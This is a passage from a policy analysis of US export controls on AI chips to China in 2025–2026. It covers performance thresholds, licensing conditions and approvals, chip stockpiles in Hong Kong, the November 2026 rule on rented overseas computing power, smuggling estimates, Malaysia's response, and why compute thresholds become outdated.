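The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to their makers' datasheets, and without the gains from sparsity that the formula excludes, their scores are:

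- H200: 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 = 15,831
- MI325X: 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 = 20,919

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,831 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

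The MI325X is only 81 points below the processing limit of 21,000, so officials almost certainly chose that limit to admit it. A limit designed for the H200 alone could have been about a quarter lower. Officials set the 1999 computer limit in the same way, just above a server that manufacturers were about to sell.

The H200's advantage over the H20 is mostly in training, which depends more on arithmetic speed. Its memory is only 20% faster, so the advantage is small when a model is writing an answer for a single user.

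The threshold also moved closer to the best American chips. When officials set it at 4,800 in October 2022, it was 30% of the score of the H100, which Nvidia was just bringing to market. The new threshold is 58% of the B200's score. The gap looks wider against Nvidia's later B300, which scores higher under the formula. But the B300's advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run models.

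The new line resembles the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan had rejected for China, but it is fixed, so the gap will widen again unless officials revise the line. According to the published rule, the change was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, but the rule contains no estimate of how much the chips would add to Chinese military or AI computing.

### The conditions on each sale

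Officials review an application case by case only if the exporter certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions, or commits to supply that certification before export. Otherwise, they presume refusal, as before.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first American sale to the date of the licence application. If American customers have bought two million H200s, Nvidia can send up to one million to China. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero, so Nvidia could not design another chip to fit just under the threshold, as it did with the H20. The rule's summary also limits the easier treatment to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, but the binding text does not repeat that condition.

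The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard for Nvidia to promise, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes. Outsiders would also find it hard to check, since only Nvidia and TSMC know how they would otherwise have used the capacity.

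An independent American laboratory tests samples from each batch and must have no financial interest in the sale. It checks memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed as well as TPP. The tests make it difficult to ship a chip that is faster than declared, but they provide no information about the buyer.

**Customer screening.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or weapons-related user. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens remote users, and list any remote users who are in, or have owners in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer through the American seller. The computer controls of the 1990s had the same weakness.

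The easier review also applies only to buyers in China and Macau. If Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, wants H200s for a data center in Shenzhen, officials weigh the application case by case, but they presume refusal if the chips are for its own data center in Malaysia. This difference follows from the rule's wording but makes little sense as security policy, because an American inspector would have a better chance of visiting the chips in Malaysia.

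### What officials approved

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally secret licensing records that showed how officials had used the rule. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported.

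Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that officials had approved only about one chip in four and were not approving everything "willy nilly". The totals support his reading, and the approval rate was far lower than for computers in 2001, when approval was nearly automatic. But the records do not show that officials refused the other 2.5 million chips on security grounds. Some applications may have been pending or withdrawn, and the volume cap may have ruled out others. Nvidia and AMD would have needed to sell 6.8 million chips in the United States to sell 3.4 million to China under the cap.

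The buyers are more troubling than the number of chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who had criticised the subsidiary guidance, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review. A BIS spokesperson, commenting on the released records, said that several agencies consult on licensing decisions. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers were added to the list only after officials had approved their licences. Tencent, however, had been on it since January 2025. The chip rule excludes "military end users" but defines them separately from the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still qualify.

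The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, suspects are fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales through them. If it had, the customer screening failed at a simple task, since a visit to their offices would have raised questions.

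On the same day, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

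The account relies on anonymous sources, and "recent months" may refer to a period after May, when the released records end. If the account is right, it matters more than the approval rate, because case-by-case review protects security only if the reviewing departments can stop a bad sale. The normal procedure for settling their disagreements takes time, and an official in a hurry would want to avoid that delay.

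### How few chips arrived

The approvals led to almost no deliveries for months. The records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle, limiting H200 imports to avoid relying on American technology. In August it let Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, take their first deliveries. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China, too, was now licensing imports case by case.

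By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small quantities had entered the mainland by indirect routes. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stored chips had already cleared US controls. A Chinese decision, which Beijing could reverse at any time, kept them out of mainland data centers.

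On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with an estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip and an H200 costs several times that. Most of the stored chips may have arrived after the quarter ended, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sales. The estimate may also be too high.

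### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales would rather China bought American chips than learned to do without them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to switch, and revenue from the sales pays for Nvidia's research. Huang was still defending sales to China in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

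Demand for the chips supports part of this argument. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which officials do not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay such prices if Chinese chips could do the same work well enough.

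But the Chinese government did not let this dependence grow. Within weeks of Lutnick's remark, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that in July 2026 officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the same report.

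This policy gave Chinese developers American chips for the work where domestic chips were weakest, and reserved much of the remaining market for domestic manufacturers. That was nearly the opposite of what Lutnick wanted. American officials can decide which chips to offer, but Beijing can accept only as many as it needs until its own industry catches up.

### Lewis's argument that controls breed rivals

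James Lewis, a technology analyst who worked on export controls at the State and Commerce departments, argues more generally that controls on a commercial technology both give the target country a reason to build its own industry and reduce the revenue of the American companies that would otherwise stay ahead. Satellites are the usual example. After the United States tightened its satellite export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer built satellites without controlled American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions.

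The drone market gives the argument mixed support. Gulf states that Washington refused did turn to China, but Turkey succeeded with drones too small for the missile threshold to cover. The chip market strongly supports the part of the argument about buyers' motives. Huawei's customers had little reason to accept weaker chips and unfamiliar software while they could buy Nvidia's best, but after 2022 they could no longer do so.

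However, China had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, and set up a national investment fund for the purpose in 2014. The controls made this effort more urgent. They also made it harder, because the United States and its allies restricted the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers needed, an obstacle that European satellite makers had not faced.

Beijing restricted imports even after Washington had agreed to sell. If controls had been the main cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency, relaxing them should have slowed it. Lewis's supporters can reply that the controls had already damaged trust, and that a supplier that bans a chip in April and allows it in July will not win much of it back. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for the H200 decision. If China will build its own industry whatever Washington does, the United States is giving up part of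 its lead in exchange for revenue and some goodwill.

### How much computing power the sales add

Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" next to the AI chip market, while McGuire found the approvals astonishing. They disagree partly because they compare the chips with different things. A few hundred thousand older chips are a tiny share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but China makes far fewer chips than Nvidia sells. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Institute for Progress, which opposes the sales, estimated that Huawei had parts for about a million 910C chips in total.

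The answer also depends on which chips one counts. The table converts H200s into Huawei 910Cs by assuming that a 910C has 60% of the performance of an H100 and that an H200 is no better than an H100. The second assumption understates the H200's performance, because the H200 has faster memory.

| Stage | H200s or equivalents | Equivalent in Huawei 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | 5.7 million |
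| Approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 1.5 million |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1 million |
| Beijing's reported ceiling | Under 200,000 | Under 330,000 |
| Delivered to one large company | About 10,000 | 17,000 |

The United States approved the sale to China of more AI computing power than Huawei could make from its whole estimated stock of parts. The approved total was also more than 17 times the ordinary three-year allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Poland or Switzerland. Known deliveries have added little to China's computing power so far. At the training speed assumed earlier for H100s, a company with 10,000 H200s would need almost ten months to train a model with 10^26 operations, while all the approved chips working together would need between three and four days.

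Approvals are a better measure of the American threshold than deliveries. They show what American officials were willing to let China have, while the small number of deliveries reflects Chinese policy. Nvidia has described the volumes as limited and the conditions as strict, and the conditions probably held the total down. But the January rule would not have kept the approved 880,000 chips out of China if Beijing had wanted them.

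A larger addition may come from chips below the old threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If each card scored just under 4,800 TPP, the order would provide as much processing performance as about 900,000 H200s, roughly the number officials approved in six months. The smaller cards are much harder to combine for training, but they can run a great many models.

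### Summits and the November backlash

The H200 decision grew out of diplomacy, so each later meeting between the two presidents was a chance to extend or withdraw it. Reuters describes the arrangement as a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither produced an announced agreement on chips.

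The Shenzhen meeting did not produce one either. China's official account left out chip controls, and a new American rule restricting Chinese access to AI chips took effect the same day, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group still counted the easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the year's talks, and thought the United States had gained nothing strategic in return. Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were far below what Beijing had promised, and rare earth shipments had not recovered.

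In December 2025, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy for the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, chips had to fall below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and exporters had to meet conditions that included independent testing in the United States.

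Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their truce expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing has threatened to retaliate against new chip restrictions, and its control over rare earths makes the threat more credible. Neither Nvidia's halt nor the Shenzhen meeting changed the January 2026 rule, so American officials can still approve H200 sales to China under the same limits.

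## 2026: Controls are extended to rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, but a customer who sends a job to a data center in Malaysia gets back only the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

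Sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Malaysian data center owned by a Chinese company. They generally did not need one if a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned it, and that owner could rent the chips to Chinese customers. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that BIS was mapping these rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Nvidia then set its cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, as Downing described in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), so a partner with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies.

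### How much computing power Chinese firms reached

Chinese developers also used smuggled chips. Researchers usually count both kinds in H100 equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-supported estimate of chip smuggling. It found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. To allow for undetected smuggling, it put the true total between 290,000, about the documented number, and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

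China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs records can differ for innocent reasons. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

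Rented computing power is harder to count because no chips cross the Chinese border. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, reports that American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. After allowing for what American AI developers rent, it estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million, and its main finding is how wide that range is. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post forecast that puts remote access at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

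ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total computing power. One writer added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk warns that the second method involves much more guesswork and that both figures could be wrong.

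*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The other figures roughly support this. Epoch AI's median implies that there are about 2 million H100 equivalents in China. Adding the lowest rental estimate brings the total to about 2.7 million, of which 1.3 million would be smuggled or rented. Smuggling and renting probably gave Chinese developers far more computing power than the H200 licences did, since few of the licensed chips had reached mainland data centers.

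### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the seller knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies from certain countries. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Computing power is "significant" if its combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12,000,000.

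The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, without the gains from sparsity.

| Hardware | TPP each | Largest whole number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chip | 15,831 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2.88 million | 4 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4.32 million | 2 |

A single rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next system, would score between 10 and 14 million at the speeds Nvidia announced, depending on which of the two 4-bit figures officials used.

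The limit is low enough to prevent the largest training runs. At the training speed assumed earlier for H100s, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and 758 chips of similar speed could repeat that work in about five months. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import 1,700 H100s a year as small orders, more than twice this limit.

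Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Officials add up the computing power that all covered customers receive at a site, and they count "linked data centers" as one site. Morrison Foerster explains that these are data centers connected so that they can pool hardware, share work and keep copies of the same data. The rule also applies to a controlled American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value. If a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence.

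Officials review applications case by case, which creates an odd difference between owning and renting. They still presume refusal if Tencent wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but not if it wants to rent the same number from a Malaysian company.

### Existing services and five more countries

A data center that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue the service. Otherwise, in BIS's words, it will "face future export restrictions". That threat should work well against a company that needs new chips every year, but less well against one that already has all it wants.

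The deadline also reduces the value of acting early. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Unlike the memory chips Huawei stockpiled before the 2024 controls, reserved computing power can be cut off, because the data center needs a licence to keep serving the customer.

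The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia's main data center hub, without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so the American company still needs a licence if its data center will exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

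### Why controls tightened after a year of loosening

The administration had spent most of the previous year and a half loosening chip controls, and the Megaspeed affair made that policy harder to defend. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. The rentals could be legal, but investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China.

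The week before BIS issued the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. Huang had lobbied for more sales to China and had said there was no evidence of chip smuggling, so the affair damaged the industry's case for looser controls.

It also drew attention to how slowly the government had acted. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents inspected the company with Singapore police in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Washington did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's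 exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump was speculating, but his remark is unusually direct evidence that trade diplomacy may have delayed a control.

Congress had also been pressing for action. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and would have the Commerce Department track chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

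Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau normally writes export rules itself, so the statement suggests that Bessent's side had won an argument within the administration. But Commerce still runs the licensing process. Wang (2026) writes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

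### Where the limit could weaken

A Chinese company could rent 758 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centers if no other covered customer used them. It would struggle to train one large model across all ten, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and the connection would probably make the sites "linked". Running finished models is much easier to split across sites, since each site can serve its own users. The rule will therefore restrict training more effectively than running models, including running them to produce training data. Morrison Foerster advises operators to assess whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

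The knowledge standard is another weak point. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs. The rule also requires sellers and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership. But a seller may not know who will rent the chips two years later, and American officials must detect when a foreign operator changes its customers. Companies can also disguise their nationality with a headquarters in a third country, and Grunewald describes Megaspeed as only "nominally" Singaporean.

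The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. That may be true of the software, but the chips that run it can also train a language model, and several of China's leading AI developers also run large shopping or video services. An inspector would need to see what the chips were computing to know whether the exemption applied.

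Because the control applies to exports and transfers abroad, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center inside the United States. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the government's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. The House bill would go further by bringing remote access itself under export controls.

Officials could loosen the control through licensing without changing the limit. They approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China in six months under case-by-case review, and could approve rentals as readily. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely.

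BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster tells companies that the threshold and the method of counting linked sites are key subjects to comment on. It also says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute. The trade truce with China expires nine days before the comment period ends, so officials may be weighing objections from industry and Beijing at the same time.

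### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has a lot at stake because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Shares in MN Holdings, which supplies the industry, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Others in the industry expected less damage to data centers with a broader range of customers and services.

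The Malaysian government at first urged compliance, with Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani saying on 18 November that data center operators should follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia said it would advise data centers not to host or serve them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the blacklisted companies, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

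Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line on 1 December, saying Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His remarks mostly concerned chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule concerns chips going into the country's data centers, so it is unclear how much of the rule he was rejecting.

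On 6 December Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating. He had raised the issue with Singapore and wanted ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He also pointed to Malaysia's RM100 billion in exports to the United States. That trade gives Washington leverage, because the rule lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

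## How quickly compute and capability thresholds go out of date

The effect of a fixed threshold changes even if nobody lobbies against it, because technology keeps improving on both sides of it. The best products usually move further above the threshold, so the control becomes stricter relative to them. It also becomes looser in what it allows, because a buyer who stays below the threshold can do more each year. How fast this happens depends on what the threshold measures.

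| Measure | Example | Compared with the best technology | In what a buyer can do below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's performance | 21,000 TPP | Stricter as new chips get faster | Looser as software gets more from each chip |
| Total computing power | 12 million TPP | Stricter as data centers grow | Looser as training methods improve |
| A model's training compute | 10^26 operations | Stricter as training runs grow | Looser as developers need less compute for the same ability |
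| Tested capability | A score on a hacking test | Stricter as ordinary models reach the score | Steady, if the test finds everything the model can do |

### One chip's performance

The table compares Nvidia's leading chips with the two US thresholds for exports to China. A data-center chip with a total processing performance above 4,800 needs a licence whatever its performance density, and at 21,000 or more officials refuse the licence by default. Rubin's figure is a range because Nvidia announced two 4-bit speeds for it.

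| Year | Chip | TPP | 4,800 as a share of the chip's score | 21,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 | 4,992 | 96% | – |
| 2022 | H100 | 15,831 | 30% | – |
| 2024 | B200 | 36,000 | 13% | 58% |
| 2025 | B300 | 60,000 | 8% | 35% |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 2–3% | 10–15% |

From the A100 to the B300, the top score rose 12-fold in five years, doubling about every 17 months. With Rubin included, the score doubled about every 14 months. The United States raised its computer limit at a similar pace between 1996 and 2002. To keep the chip threshold at a constant distance from the best chip, officials would have to raise it about as often as their predecessors raised the computer limit, and they would face the same pressure to raise it too far.

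Part of the rise comes from the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run models. For training, the 21,000 threshold was therefore closer to 58% of the best 2025 chip's performance (the B200 figure) than to 35% (the B300 figure).

A growing gap also matters less if buyers can manage without the newest chip. An H200's speed is fixed, but developers find ways to train a given model with fewer operations. And as ordinary graphics cards get faster, more of them pass the 4,800 threshold. Officials must then process more applications for products of little concern or make more exceptions.

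### Total computing power

Data centers are growing even faster than chips are improving. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, American officials planned to raise a trusted company's allowance about 2.8-fold a year to keep pace with the largest clusters.

An ordinary country's allowance under that rule was fixed at 790 million TPP, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. One estimate put the world's stock at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by May 2026, which made the allowance about 0.25% of the total. If that stock grew as fast as the trusted companies' allowance, the same 790 million would be about 0.03% two years later. It would also cover far fewer of the newer chips, about 13,000 B300s or between 4,000 and 5,600 Rubins.

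The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP on rented computing power is also fixed. Once data centers mainly rent out Rubin racks, renting even one whole rack to a Chinese customer may bring a data center under the licence requirement.

Yet the same limit lets a customer train more capable models over time. It allows 758 H200s, which would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The same chips could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today in about 14 months by late 2028, and in less than five months by late 2029. The customer could by then reproduce the results of today's largest training runs, which the limit now rules out, though developers with bigger clusters would have more capable models by then.

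### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for measuring a model's training compute. They point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it with little effort afterwards, and that a company renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer who uses less to avoid the threshold usually ends up with a weaker one. The measure also spares small companies, because training runs large enough to cross the threshold are expensive.

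They wanted compute to be only a first filter. A model above the threshold would come to the government's attention and undergo tests, and the results would determine what safeguards it needed. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

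Requiring an export licence imposes a heavier burden than requiring tests. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary restrictions based on compute if officials can lift them when they prove unnecessary. The abandoned American control on model weights only partly met that condition. Its threshold could rise with the best open model, but it did not exempt models that tests had shown to be harmless.

Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason a training-compute threshold gets looser. As developers find better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods, each ability takes fewer operations to train. The table shows how the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall under three assumed rates of improvement.

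| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate of efficiency improvement, the compute needed to achieve the same capability is well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations after two years, and it falls below the European threshold of 10^25 about a month later. Even at the slowest rate, a developer can achieve that capability with less than 10^26 operations within months.

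Training that follows the main run can have a similar effect all at once. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They nevertheless advised counting only the main run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker for reasoning models, which developers improve through long periods of trial and feedback.

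**Distillation** means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Take a student with 70 billion weights that learns from 2 trillion tokens of the teacher's writing. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it:

- training the student: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations
- writing the text with a 500-billion-weight teacher: 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion = 2 × 10^24 operations

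The American control did not count the compute used to prepare data, so the student's counted compute would have been less than a hundredth of the threshold. The EU's law suggests counting the compute used to produce artificial training data, but the combined total of 2.8 × 10^24 operations is still below its threshold. The student will not match its teacher at everything, but it may still acquire the particular skill that worried the government. Its developer needs only access to the teacher's answers, which a control on exporting weights does not restrict.

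A training-compute threshold does not count **run-time compute**, the operations used to run a model after training. Many models do better on hard problems if they can write long chains of reasoning or make several attempts. A 70-billion-weight model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses 1.4 × 10^16 operations, so it could do this about seven billion times before matching one training run of 10^26 operations. The buyer does this work after the export, and the amount the buyer can do cannot be determined from the model's training compute. Limits on chips and data centers do affect it, which is one reason to keep them even if training compute becomes a poor guide to capability.

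As dangerous abilities become possible with less compute than the threshold, more ordinary models exceed it. A threshold of 10^26 operations was at the frontier in January 2025, when American officials knew of no open model trained with more. Under the assumptions used earlier, a company with 100,000 H100s can now perform that many operations in 29 days. If developers devoted a tenth of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents to training, they would have enough capacity for about 250 such runs a year. The actual number of models is much lower, because developers combine their chips for larger runs and spend many operations on experiments.

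Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The EU's threshold has no formula for adjusting to this growth. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly, which would reduce the number of models covered but leave more of the older abilities uncovered.

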